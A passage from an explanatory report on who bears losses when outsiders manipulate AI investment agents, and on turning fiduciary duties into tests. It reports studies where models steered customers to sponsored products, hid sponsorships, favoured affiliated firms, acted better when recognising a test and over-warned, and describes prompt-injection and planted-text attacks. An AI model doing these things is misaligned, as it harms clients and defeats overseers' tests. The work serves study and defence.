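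State law is also the client's best route to damages. He could sue the firm for negligence, breach of contract or breach of fiduciary duty. The SEC acknowledged in its 2019 interpretation that advisers also have obligations under state law, which may differ from the federal standard.

Negligence claims face a further obstacle. In many states, the economic loss rule bars recovery for financial losses that do not result from injury or property damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, and the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not sue the gas company in negligence for the income they lost as a result. Judges worry that without the rule, one mistake could lead to endless claims, and they prefer to let people divide financial risks by contract. But courts commonly let clients sue professional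 advisers for such losses, so the rule should protect the adviser much less than it protects the companies behind the software.

The client would also have to prove how much the breach cost him. If the funds that the agent sold to pay for the stock fell by 10 per cent over the same period, he would have lost $12,000 anyway, and the firm would argue that it owes him only $48,000.

A small firm may be unable to pay even that, especially if the same page misled many of its clients. Its insurance may not cover the claims either. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion for professional and fiduciary liability policies that removes coverage for claims arising from almost any use of AI. A client could win a case against a firm whose policy has this exclusion and still collect very little.

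### The brokerage

If the retiree connected an outside agent to her brokerage account, she may have no adviser to sue. She could bring a claim against the brokerage through FINRA arbitration, in which private arbitrators decide the dispute instead of a court. FINRA's rules require a broker to arbitrate if a customer demands it, and most brokerage contracts require the customer to arbitrate too. An adviser that isn't a FINRA member doesn't have to arbitrate unless it agrees to.

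Arbitration is usually quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. A single arbitrator normally decides claims of $50,000 or less from written submissions, unless the customer asks for a hearing. Arbitrators can treat Reg BI and FINRA's rules as evidence of what a careful broker would do, even though courts generally do not let customers sue a broker solely for breaking those rules. But arbitrators need not explain an award unless both sides ask them to, and courts can overturn one only on narrow grounds. The first disputes over manipulated agents could therefore end without the public learning why the customer won or lost. No published award or court decision seems to concern a trade by such an agent.

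The brokerage's best defence is that it only carried out orders. In *de Kwiatkowski v. Bear, Stearns* (2002), a wealthy customer lost hundreds of millions of dollars on currency trades and blamed his broker for not warning him. A jury awarded him $111.5 million, but the federal appeals court in New York reversed the verdict. It held that because he made his own trading decisions, the broker had no general duty to watch his account or volunteer advice, even though its staff had often advised him.

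That precedent helps a brokerage whose customer brings her own agent, but it is a much weaker defence for a brokerage that built the agent, because the customer may not have made the decision. The court also did not rule out exceptions in special circumstances, such as when a customer plainly cannot look after her own interests. The retiree might argue that a brokerage had reason to act if it saw hundreds of agents buying the same obscure stock within an hour.

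### The model developer

According to the law firm ZwillGen, when a professional uses software, the professional is usually liable for malpractice, their firm for poor supervision, and the toolmaker for design flaws. When an agent deals directly with the retiree, there is no professional to sue, so a claim against the toolmaker becomes more tempting.

If the agent is built in, the customer has no contract with its developer, but she could still sue the developer under product liability law. She would first have to show that a language model is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. Courts may treat chatbots differently. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's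 app to proceed in a lawsuit against the company by the mother of a boy who had killed himself.

That case concerned a death, but the retiree lost money. Product liability generally covers injuries and damage to other property, and the economic loss rule usually bars claims for purely financial losses. So the retiree's claim would probably fail even if a court accepted that the model was a product.

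She would also need to prove that the design was defective, which in many states means identifying a reasonable alternative design. A system like CaMeL, which keeps outside text away from the model that plans, would be a good candidate. The developer could answer that CaMeL completed fewer tasks and that it would not have stopped false news from misleading the agent.

Causation is also hard to establish. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that outsiders usually can't tell why a system produced a harmful output. Without internal logs or the developer's instructions, they can't tell whether the cause was poor testing, a reckless choice or a deliberate trade-off between risks. The deployer can more easily pursue the developer because it has a contract and some of the logs, but software contracts often cap what the developer must pay.

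### The customer's own share

The customer bears any loss she cannot recover from someone else, and her own conduct can reduce what she recovers. In most states, a court reduces negligence damages by the claimant's share of the fault. If the court found the retiree 25 per cent responsible for a $40,000 loss because she had switched off trade approvals, she would receive $30,000.

If she discovers the purchase and keeps the stock in the hope that it will recover, the brokerage can argue that she ratified the trade, meaning that she adopted it as her own. It would be unfair for her to wait and complain only if the price falls. She also can't recover the loss from the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which replaces missing cash and securities when a brokerage fails but does not cover bad investments.

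### Disclaimers and hedge clauses

An adviser has little freedom to shift these losses to retail clients by contract. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of FamilyWealth Advisers, LLC and FamilyWealth Asset Management, LLC* (2026), two affiliated advisers used contracts that made them liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The SEC found the contracts misleading even though one clause said that clients kept their rights under securities law. Another clause required clients to cover the firms' losses from their own negligence, or even intentional misconduct, by the firms.

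Both firms had compliance manuals that prohibited hedge clauses. An SEC examination led them to remove the worst wording in spring 2024, but they kept the rest until December. They paid $150,000 in total, according to Akin.

Deployers of AI have used similar terms. Global Predictions, one of the two firms the SEC charged in 2024 with making false claims about AI, had a contract that purported to free it from "any claim or demand". The law firm Stradley Ronon (2024) notes that the contract also required clients to cover third-party claims arising from their use of the service. An adviser that disclaimed liability for all losses caused by "third-party content" would have the same problem, because some of those losses could result from its own negligence.

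An SEC penalty for a hedge clause does not compensate the client, though it may help the client realise he can sue. Stoll Berne, a law firm that represents investors, suggests in its post *Registered Investment Advisers Sanctioned for Unlawful Attempts to Limit Liability to Investors* that state securities law, such as Oregon's, may give him a claim despite the clause.

Brokers can't contract out of the Securities Exchange Act either, including Reg BI. But when Robinhood tells customers that all investment decisions are theirs, it is trying to show that Reg BI never applied, rather than asking them to waive it. An arbitrator could reject that description if Robinhood's own agent chose the stock. Model developers have more freedom to limit their liability, because ordinary state contract law governs their terms. Courts often enforce such limits for ordinary negligence, but are more sceptical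 when the other party is a consumer or the negligence was gross.

### Is a hijacked trade an unauthorised transaction?

Federal law typically limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised transactions to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card if she gives her bank adequate notice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). If the same limits applied to the retiree's purchase of the planted stock, she would recover nearly all her money.

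Regulation E, which protects consumers who make electronic transfers, almost certainly does not cover securities trades that a manipulated agent places through a regulated broker. It excludes any transfer whose main purpose is to buy or sell a security through such a broker. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.3 Coverage* gives the example of a telephone order to a stockbroker. An agent's order through MCP is the modern equivalent, and the exclusion applies regardless of who placed the order or why.

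According to the same page, however, the exclusion does not cover a debit card that draws on a securities account to buy goods or obtain cash. If a hijacked agent used such a card to pay a thief, Regulation E could apply, and the dispute would be about whether the retiree had authorised the payment.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats that dispute as largely settled in the bank's favour. On this view, a customer who gives her credentials to a person or an AI system is responsible for what follows, even if it exceeds what she intended. She is not responsible if she had told the bank she was withdrawing permission, or if the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) is more cautious, warning that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes and that federal regulators have issued no specific guidance.

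Hijacking gives the customer an argument that an ordinary mistake does not. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and without benefit to her. The definition excludes transfers by anyone she gave her card or password to. The retiree gave her credentials to the agent's provider, not to the outsider, so she could argue that the outsider initiated the payment and used the agent as a tool. The bank would reply that the agent initiated it with credentials she had supplied. Her argument is much weaker if the agent was deceived rather than hijacked, because it was still acting on her instructions.

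For securities, the closest rule is in Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted. A broker that transfers a customer's securities on an ineffective order must restore them. This could help the retiree if the agent sold her existing funds to pay for the planted stock. But an order is effective if it comes from someone with power under agency law to act for her, and the broker would argue that she gave her agent standing permission to trade.

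Private rules could protect customers better. The bankers' association notes that the major card networks voluntarily promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised transactions, and suggests that the industry write similar network rules for agents. FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* describes a white paper in which an industry coalition and Meta propose "intent mandates", which would define the scope of an agent's authority. If the retiree's mandate limited any one stock to $10,000, a brokerage that could read the mandate would know that a $50,000 order was unauthorised.

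### Whose act is the agent's trade?

Agency law governs people who act for others. Desai (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quotes a standard definition of agency in which one person agrees that another may act for her, subject to her control. Software cannot be an agent in this sense because it is not a legal person and can't consent to the role. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction unexpectedly.

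A program's acts can therefore bind its user much as her own would. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading software on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price after the exchange's systems failed. The exchange cancelled the trades, and Singapore's highest court held that this broke its contract. The judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, because the program only followed the rules he had given it. That test is harder to apply to a language model, because its developer never wrote a rule about mining stocks.

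Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents fit agency law badly because control is spread among too many parties. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds tools and instructions, and the user supplies a goal. An outsider can also influence the agent's reasoning through prompt injection, whereas influencing a human agent takes persuasion or bribery. In one case they cite, an impostor gained administrator access to an AI agent just by copying its owner's display name.

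They also reject the rule that an employer answers for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of the job. Courts decide what falls within that scope partly by asking whether the employee was serving personal purposes. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), for example, the government had to pay after a drunken sailor returning to his ship opened valves on a drydock and partly sank it. AI agents have no personal motives, so the usual tests give little guidance.

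Holding someone responsible for software doesn't require calling the software an agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, provides that programs can form contracts even if no person reviews what they do. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" if their actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound. The Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* proposes focusing on who delegated authority to the system.

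A small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), supports this approach. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The reply is right that the trade is valid, so the stranger who sold the planted stock on the exchange can keep his money, whoever controlled the retiree's agent. But that does not settle who should repay her. If the brokerage supplied the agent, attributing the agent's actions to the brokerage makes it hard for the brokerage to blame the software, as it did for Air Canada. If she connected the agent herself, she used it and delegated authority to it, so the same principle attributes its actions to her. Control is divided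 in that case, and contract and tort law have to determine how much of the loss she can pass on.

### Which rule would produce the most care?

A rule about losses also affects who tries to prevent them. Suppose manipulation would cost the average customer $10 a year if nobody took precautions. The deployer could limit the size of trades, which would cost $2 per customer and prevent $7 of losses. The customer could check unusual trades, which would cost her $1 in time and prevent another $2. If each party takes only the precautions that save it money, three rules give these results:

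| Who bears the loss | Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Customer | $1 | $8 | $9 |
| The deployer | Deployer | $2 | $3 | $5 |
| Whoever could have prevented it most cheaply | Both | $3 | $1 | $4 |

When customers bear all the losses, the deployer has no direct reason to spend $2 on preventing them. Competition might give it a reason, since a customer should gladly pay $2 to avoid $7 of losses. But she would have to know which agents were safer, and developers' published figures are of limited help.

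If the deployer must pay for all losses from manipulation, it has a strong reason to set limits and demand better models, but the customer has no reason to check her trades. She could also keep the profits from manipulated trades and claim only for the losses. Manipulated trades can make money, as some did in Wang and Saxena's simulation, so a deployer could pay out large sums in a year when manipulation left its customers better off overall. The deployer might respond by charging more or refusing to trade small stocks.

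The threat of liability also weakens once the losses exceed what the deployer owns. If one page caused 500 clients to lose $60,000 each, the firm would owe $30 million. A start-up with $2 million has no more reason to prevent a $30 million loss than a $2 million one, unless it has insurance and the insurer requires precautions.

Sharing the loss produces the lowest total in the table, but someone has to work out what each party could have done to prevent it. If disputes over that cost more than $1 per customer, making the deployer pay for everything is cheaper. Good logs would help keep the cost of disputes down. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof onto a defendant that controls the relevant evidence, which would also encourage deployers to keep such logs.

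The cheapest precaution depends on the attack and on who supplied the agent. A developer can train its model to resist hijacking but may know nothing about the retiree's finances. A brokerage can block an oversized order without knowing what the agent read. If the retiree brings her own agent, the developer and the brokerage could each prevent part of the loss, and she could prevent some of it by continuing to require her approval for the agent's actions.

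The think tank interface draws an analogy with UK law on automated vehicles, which moves responsibility from the user to the manufacturer or software developer as the user loses control of the driving. By that logic, the retiree should bear less of the loss if her agent bought the stock while she slept than if she had approved the purchase. But she lost that control because she chose to switch off approvals, and that choice is the best reason to blame her. The deployer, however, chose to offer her that switch and was in a much better position to know how often agents are fooled.

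## Can the duties be turned into tests of an agent's behaviour?

A deployer has to test its agent to learn how often outsiders can fool it. Most published security tests count successful attacks, but a judge or regulator would ask whether the agent gave suitable, careful and loyal advice. Testers can measure part of this, and researchers have begun to do so, mostly in tests that don't include an attacker.

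### From duties to measurements

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out six steps for designing or auditing an AI system whose operator owes fiduciary duties. The first four are to establish the context in which the system works, identify the people it must serve, assess their interests, and decide how to combine those interests when they conflict. The last two, which depend on the first four, are to check whether the system is loyal to those interests and whether it is careful enough for its context.

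The first two steps are easy for the retiree's agent. The context is retail investment advice, which already has rules, and the agent must serve the retiree, not the fund manager whose brochure it reads. The third step, assessing her interests, is harder. Her past behaviour is a poor guide, since people often want an adviser because they make bad decisions alone. The law sometimes supplies a standard. Under the prudent investor rule, for example, a trustee can follow modern portfolio theory instead of working out each beneficiary's interests individually. The fourth step matters when one agent serves thousands of clients, because buying a thinly traded stock for the first client can raise the price for the last.

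Benthall and Shekman describe loyalty as a general rule against conflicts of interest combined with narrower, field-specific duties such as disclosure. Narrower duties are easier to test. The table shows one way to turn the duties into tests in the retiree's case. The pass marks are illustrative, and no regulator has set them.

| Duty | What a tester can observe | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
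| Suitability | Whether the portfolio stays within limits set by the client's profile | No single stock above 5% of her savings, and a year's living costs in cash |
| Care | Whether the agent checks claims and asks for missing facts | It looks for a company filing before acting on a takeover report, and asks when she will need the money |
| Loyalty | Whether planted or paid-for content moves money towards whoever benefits from it | It chooses the same fund with and without the content |
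| Disclosure | Whether the agent names a conflict without a prompt | It tells her that the fund's manager pays the brokerage before it recommends the fund |

*RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models keep to an assigned role, similarly turns the duty of care into behaviour that can be tested. One of its rules requires a financial adviser to understand the client's situation before giving personalised advice, even if the client is impatient. A tester can check this by playing a client who leaves out her age and demands an immediate answer.

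The Stanford brief on loyalty by Genasci Smith and colleagues proposes four obligations for companies that develop or deploy agents. They would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and stop it from steering the user towards the company's products or partners at the user's expense. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agreed to other uses. They would also need the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

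A tester could check the last obligation by counting the orders an agent placed without approval. The rule on data is the hardest to test from outside, because misuse of a client's data may leave no trace in the recommendation. An auditor would have to inspect the company's systems.

A single customer can rarely detect steering, because she does not see the options her agent rejected. A tester who sends the agent requests from hundreds of invented customers can find a pattern that would not be visible in any single case.

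### The same client, with and without the outsider

The most direct test of manipulation gives an agent the same client and the same evidence twice, once with an outsider's content and once without. Take the 60-year-old with $400,000 whose agent bought the mining stock. Let *c* be his profile, *e* the honest evidence and *z* the outsider's content. Let *w* be the share of his money that the agent puts into the outsider's stock. An agent can answer differently each time, so the tester runs both versions many times and compares the averages:

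tilt = average *w*(*c*, *e* + *z*) − average *w*(*c*, *e*)

The client's loss compares what the two sets of portfolios are worth to him:

loss = average *V*(*c*, *e*) − average *V*(*c*, *e* + *z*)

Here *V* is the value of the portfolio to this client. The tester calculates it from the true facts and reduces it for any risk the client cannot afford.

Suppose the tester runs each version 100 times. The agent never buys the mining stock without the planted text, but with it the agent puts 30 per cent of his savings into the stock in three runs. The tilt is 0.9 per cent of his savings. If the stock is really worth half its price, the average loss is $1,800, ignoring the extra risk. That average comes from three clients losing $60,000 each and the other 97 losing nothing, so the tester should report the failure rate and the largest loss as well as the averages.

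If the agent only gives advice, the loss also depends on whether clients take it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, found that participants responded substantially to a model's recommendations. The recommendations mostly changed how much risk participants took, with no robust improvement in returns for that risk. So a measure of loss that ignored risk would miss much of the effect of bad advice.

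The test needs no view about the ideal portfolio, but it does require *z* to be uninformative, meaning that someone who knew who wrote *z*, and why, would not change their estimate of any investment's prospects. In symbols, *P*(*R* | *e*, *z*) = *P*(*R* | *e*), where *R* is the investments' future returns. A hidden command to buy a mining stock is no evidence that the company has found gold. If anything, it is a reason for suspicion, so an agent that moved away from the stock would not have failed.

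False news is harder to classify. The tester knows that a takeover report is false, but the agent doesn't, and a sensible adviser might give the report a little weight. The test is fair only if the agent could have discovered that the report was false, for instance from company filings that contradict it. A large tilt would then suggest that the agent did not check, which is a failure of care.

An agent that ignored all new information would have a tilt of zero, but it would also keep a client invested in a company whose chief executive really had been arrested for fraud. The tester therefore needs a third version, in which the news is true and reliable sources confirm it. The agent should respond to the news in that version.

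Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) built a similar test in *Same Person, Different Advice*, but varied the client's own answers instead of an outsider's content. They asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, how much of a household's savings to put in stocks. The 800 profiles came from real US households that had answered the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009, and the two versions of each profile differed only in that answer.

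When the answer changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating a prompt unchanged moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points. The repeats were needed to tell how much of the larger movement was random.

A second experiment, on 200 of the households, separated unwanted changes in advice from legitimate ones. The client's answer about risk moved by one level. In one version he then explained that he had picked the wrong statement, and in another that he had changed his mind. Models that advised without hearing the explanation changed their advice by an average of 33.5 points in both cases. A warning that such answers are unreliable cut the unwanted change to 17.8 points, but it also removed about half of the response to a real change of mind. When the adviser asked one clarifying question first, the unwanted change fell to 1.9 points, and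 the response to a real change of mind was slightly larger than before.

This result is encouraging for the duty to ask about missing or doubtful facts. But the researchers wrote the question and gave the clients clear answers, so the experiment does not show that a model would ask on its own. Nor does the experiment carry over exactly to planted text, because an agent cannot settle a doubtful takeover report by asking the person who planted it and would have to consult an independent source.

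### How many trials are enough?

If an agent fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a firm runs 3,000 random trials and sees no failures. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.1 per cent, and an agent with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 trials less than 5 per cent of the time. The firm can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

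Such a low rate is less comforting when someone is trying to cause a failure. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent try has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. At 0.1 per cent, 1,000 tries give him about the same chance, and software can easily produce 1,000 web pages.

Real attackers also study what failed and change it, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did, rather than choosing their text at random. The 0.1 per cent bound applies only to the kinds of content the firm included in its trials.

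The trials may also be less independent than they look. If the firm wrote 30 hostile pages and ran each one 100 times, it has 3,000 runs but only 30 different attacks. The clean record is then closer to 30 trials as evidence about a page the firm has not seen, and the bound rises to about 10 per cent.

Comparing two versions takes even more runs. Suppose the agent buys the mining stock 1 per cent of the time without the planted text and 2 per cent with it. The tester would need about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.

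These tests need not be expensive. Bakshi and colleagues spent about $98 on 47,264 requests for their main audit and its checks. A full agent that searches the web and places simulated orders would cost more per run, but a firm should be able to afford a few thousand runs.

The tester should also use the product that customers use, because a firm that tested only the bare model would learn little about how it behaves with search tools, stored memory and the firm's own instructions. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 answers to shopping questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. They advise auditors to repeat requests and to test under the conditions that consumers face.

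### Does the advice fit the client?

Suitability is difficult to score because there is no official correct portfolio. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, avoided this problem by testing which facts about a client affected the advice. They invented 1,000 clients whose ages, incomes and savings varied almost independently, and asked GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models to build each client a portfolio from 20 products. They then fitted simple statistical models that predicted the portfolios from the clients' details.

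Stated risk tolerance carried 57 to 88 per cent of the predictive weight across most of the models, while income hardly mattered. Ross and Lo summarise the imbalance by squaring each factor's share of the weight and adding up the squares, which gives 1 if a single factor carries all the weight and 0.1 if ten factors count equally. For GPT-4o's allocation to shares, the result was 0.78. The weight was spread more widely in the largest GPT-5.4 model.

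If the retiree called herself an aggressive investor because her last fund did well, a model that relied mainly on that answer might put most of the savings she lives on into shares. Ross and Lo conclude that advice based on one factor fails the legal standard of suitability. That goes a little too far, because the standard applies to the recommendation itself, and many clients would get a defensible portfolio this way. But FINRA requires brokers to collect many other facts, which has little point if those facts don't affect the advice.

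When the models could search the web, their portfolios became more diversified, but the three GPT-5.4 models recommended more similar portfolios to different clients, possibly because they all found the same popular products. Nobody had planted content for them to find, so web search can make advice less personal even without manipulation.

When a client says nothing about risk, a careful agent should ask. A model that does not ask has to assume a risk tolerance, and *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that this default differs between models. Llama was cautious, Gemini took moderate risks very consistently, and GPT was moderately aggressive and varied the most. The retiree's portfolio could therefore depend on which model her brokerage had licensed.

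In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used more realistic questions, written by about 1,000 US adults seeking advice for themselves. They then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's answers throughout their lives. The advice was sound on the whole, and would have moved most people towards larger savings buffers and diversified funds, and away from single stocks and crypto.

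The same researchers also ran a with-and-without test, adding a label such as "I am a man" to requests that did not reveal the writer's gender. The model recommended more shares to men, and the label alone accounted for about a third of the gap between men and women. The rest came from differences in what men and women wrote. Labels for race had essentially no effect. Gender is not on FINRA's list of facts that a broker must learn, so a firm would have trouble explaining why gender changed the advice.

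Human advisers would not do well on these tests either. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites a study of Canadian households in which advisers' characteristics explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' ages, investment horizons or risk tolerance did. But the duty is to give each client suitable advice, so a firm could not excuse a bad recommendation to the retiree by saying, even fairly, that its agent tailors advice better than many humans do.

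### Does the agent spot a fraud?

An adviser's duty of care includes recognising investments that make no sense. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested seven models on twelve investments in 3,360 conversations. Some of the investments were ordinary, such as an index fund, and others were frauds, including schemes that promised mathematically impossible returns. The study also gave 1,201 people the same advisory role. When first consulted, no model endorsed a fraud, whereas the people endorsed 13 to 14 per cent of the frauds.

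The models also resisted pressure fairly well, though unevenly. Powdthavee scored each warning from 0 to 5. After the investor pushed back once, the scores for GPT-4o mini's warnings about frauds fell by an average of 2.3 points, while Claude's and Gemini's rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave much weaker warnings about medium-risk investments than the other models did.

These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence about manipulation by outsiders than they seem. The people were not professional advisers. The description given to the models also included the signs of fraud, so the models had to recognise fraud but not investigate it. The owner of a mining stock would leave those signs out. The models also endorsed sound, low-risk investments only 44 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the people. A test that rewarded only warnings would favour an agent that warned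 against everything.

### What happens when a sponsor or owner has a stake?

Loyalty is easier to test, because the tester can create a conflict of interest and see whether the advice changes. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the models favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission. The customer could choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. In 100 trials for each combination of settings, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

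In other experiments, the model could bring up a sponsored alternative when a customer asked for a particular flight, or suggest a payday lender when a customer in financial trouble asked for advice. The table gives results for four of the models. The ranges cover customers of different means and, for some models, different amounts of reasoning.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when it raised a sponsored flight | Suggested the payday lender |
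|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | Over 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did best on steering and almost never suggested the lender, but it was the worst of the four at disclosing sponsorship. A single loyalty score would have hidden this, so steering and disclosure need separate tests. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 never recommended the more expensive flight to well-off customers in 100 trials, but its true rate of doing so could still be almost 3 per cent.

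A deployer can change some of this through its instructions, but not reliably. When Wu and colleagues told the models to consider only the customer's interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90 per cent of the time. A firm that instructs its agent to act in the client's best interest therefore has to test whether the instruction works.

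*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that customers could remove the preference for sponsored products in every model, except for harmful products such as the payday loans, by adding a request of about thirty tokens, roughly a sentence. But the customers who most need this fix are the least likely to know about it, and a firm could not fulfil its own duty by relying on clients to phrase their questions well.

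Flights are simpler than investments, since the cheaper of two similar flights is nearly always better. *FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested conflicts over shares. Eleven models received price histories and social media posts about pairs of companies, along with instructions that tied the model to one of the two by ownership. Most of the models favoured the company they were tied to, and they mentioned the tie in only 0.5 to 14 per cent of cases. Telling them to be transparent made them choose the better-performing company even less often. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may behave better, but this result is another reason to test an instruction before relying on it.

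A disclosure test should check that the agent presents a conflicting interest as a reason for caution, not just that its answer mentions the interest. In one trial in *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a model wrote in its reasoning that cancelling a research programme would save its company $75,000, lifting profits just above a target and earning the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. It also wrote that the assessment must be objective. In the same experiments, models sometimes mentioned the bonus openly but offered it as a business reason for the decision.

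The deploying firm introduced all these sponsors to the model through its own instructions, so if the model favoured them, that would be evidence of disloyalty by the firm. If the model favoured an outsider who had planted text, that would suggest a failure of care, so the tester has to record who supplied the content.

### What is hard to test

The law keeps fiduciary duties broad on purpose. Benthall and Shekman explain that a client cannot write a contract covering every situation, so courts fill the gaps later by asking what loyalty and care required. A list of tests has gaps too. Suppose the retiree mentions in passing that her sister is ill and has moved in with her. A good adviser would ask whether the retiree will now need more cash, but the tests are unlikely to cover this situation.

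Even a known question can have several good answers. One careful adviser might put 40 per cent of a client's money in shares, and another might put in 60. If a 30-year-old refuses all risk, some advisers would respect his wishes and others would try to persuade him to accept some. A tester can rule out extreme portfolios but cannot say which of these advisers is right.

Researchers often use other models to grade open-ended answers, which adds uncertainty. When Ross and Lo had two models compare the reasons given for different portfolios, the models' judgements agreed only moderately.

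Hindsight can distort a test as well as a trial. Hu and colleagues counted the company whose price rose as the correct choice, but a careful adviser might reasonably have picked the other one. Their finding that ownership shifted the advice still holds, because the shift is visible whichever company did better. To avoid hindsight, a tester should calculate the client's loss from what was knowable when the agent gave its advice. Putting 30 per cent of the client's savings into the mining stock would have been careless even if the stock had then doubled.

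Developers can also tune an agent to pass the tests. An agent limited to 5 per cent in any one stock could buy 20 very risky stocks and stay within the limit. A developer who looked only at steadiness would have counted Bakshi and colleagues' warning about unreliable answers as progress, because it made most models steadier. But the warning also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4 to 22 per cent for clients who had said they would take no risk.

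An agent may also behave better when it can recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when Wang and Saxena labelled their false news as adversarial. Secret tests that change often are harder to tune for, and an independent tester has less reason to make them easy. But if nobody outside can see the tests, a court will have more trouble deciding how much weight to give a pass.

### What would a passed test prove in a dispute?

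Benthall and Shekman say that following their steps is "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for compliance. The law could one day create a safe harbour, a set of tests that would protect any firm that passed them, but none exists for AI advisers.

Until then, a passed test is evidence that the firm took care. A firm that tested its agent on hostile pages before launch, fixed the problems it found and kept dated records would have a much better defence against a negligence claim than one that tested nothing. The records would also help protect the firm from being judged in hindsight, because they show what it knew at the time.

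How much the tests help depends on what the firm tested. An agent that resists hidden commands may still be fooled by false news. Results for one version of a model may not hold after the developer updates it, and results for an agent that needed approval for every trade do not cover one that trades without it. A written description of a test can also leave out details that matter. *Just Ask for a Table* found three ways to get the original experiments wrong while still following their published description, so a firm that wants to rely on its tests should keep the code and the full transcripts.

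Passing the tests also does not show that a particular recommendation was suitable. The 60-year-old could still argue that the firm should have capped the purchase.

Failed tests may carry more weight than passed ones. A firm that measured a 3 per cent failure rate and launched anyway could not claim ignorance, and the SEC penalised Two Sigma for responding too slowly to weaknesses it knew about. Avoiding tests would also be a poor strategy, because the risk is now public knowledge and the firm would have to explain why it had not tested for it.

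The with-and-without test could be most useful after a loss, when the client has to prove what caused it. If the firm logged everything the agent read, an expert could replay the session 200 times with the planted text and 200 times without it. Suppose the agent bought the mining stock in 40 per cent of the replays with the text and 2 per cent of those without it. If the text never discouraged a purchase, the chance that it caused this one is (40 − 2) ÷ 40, or 95 per cent. A civil claimant normally has to show only that the chance is more than 50 per cent.

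The same method could expose a disloyal firm. If an agent favoured an affiliate's funds under the firm's instructions and stopped when an expert removed one line of them, the firm would find it hard to blame the model. An ordinary client cannot see those instructions, so he would need a court or arbitrator to order the firm to produce them. He would also need the same model to test them on, and the developer may have withdrawn it by the time his case is heard.

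## Would a different legal rule work better?

To recover his $60,000 under today's rules, the client whose adviser's agent bought the mining stock would have to show that the firm had been careless, and he would probably have to sue under state law. Other rules would place different requirements on a firm whose agent an outsider has manipulated, and they might treat him better or worse. Some apply in the United Kingdom and the European Union, one is before the US Senate, and the SEC proposed another in 2023 and later dropped it.

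### The SEC's 2023 proposal

In July 2023, the SEC voted 3–2 to propose a rule for brokers and advisers whose software might favour the firm over its investors. If a firm trained its agent on data that favoured its most profitable funds, the agent could pass that bias on to every client at once. Firms can often continue despite a conflict of interest if they disclose it, but disclosure alone would not have satisfied the proposed rule.

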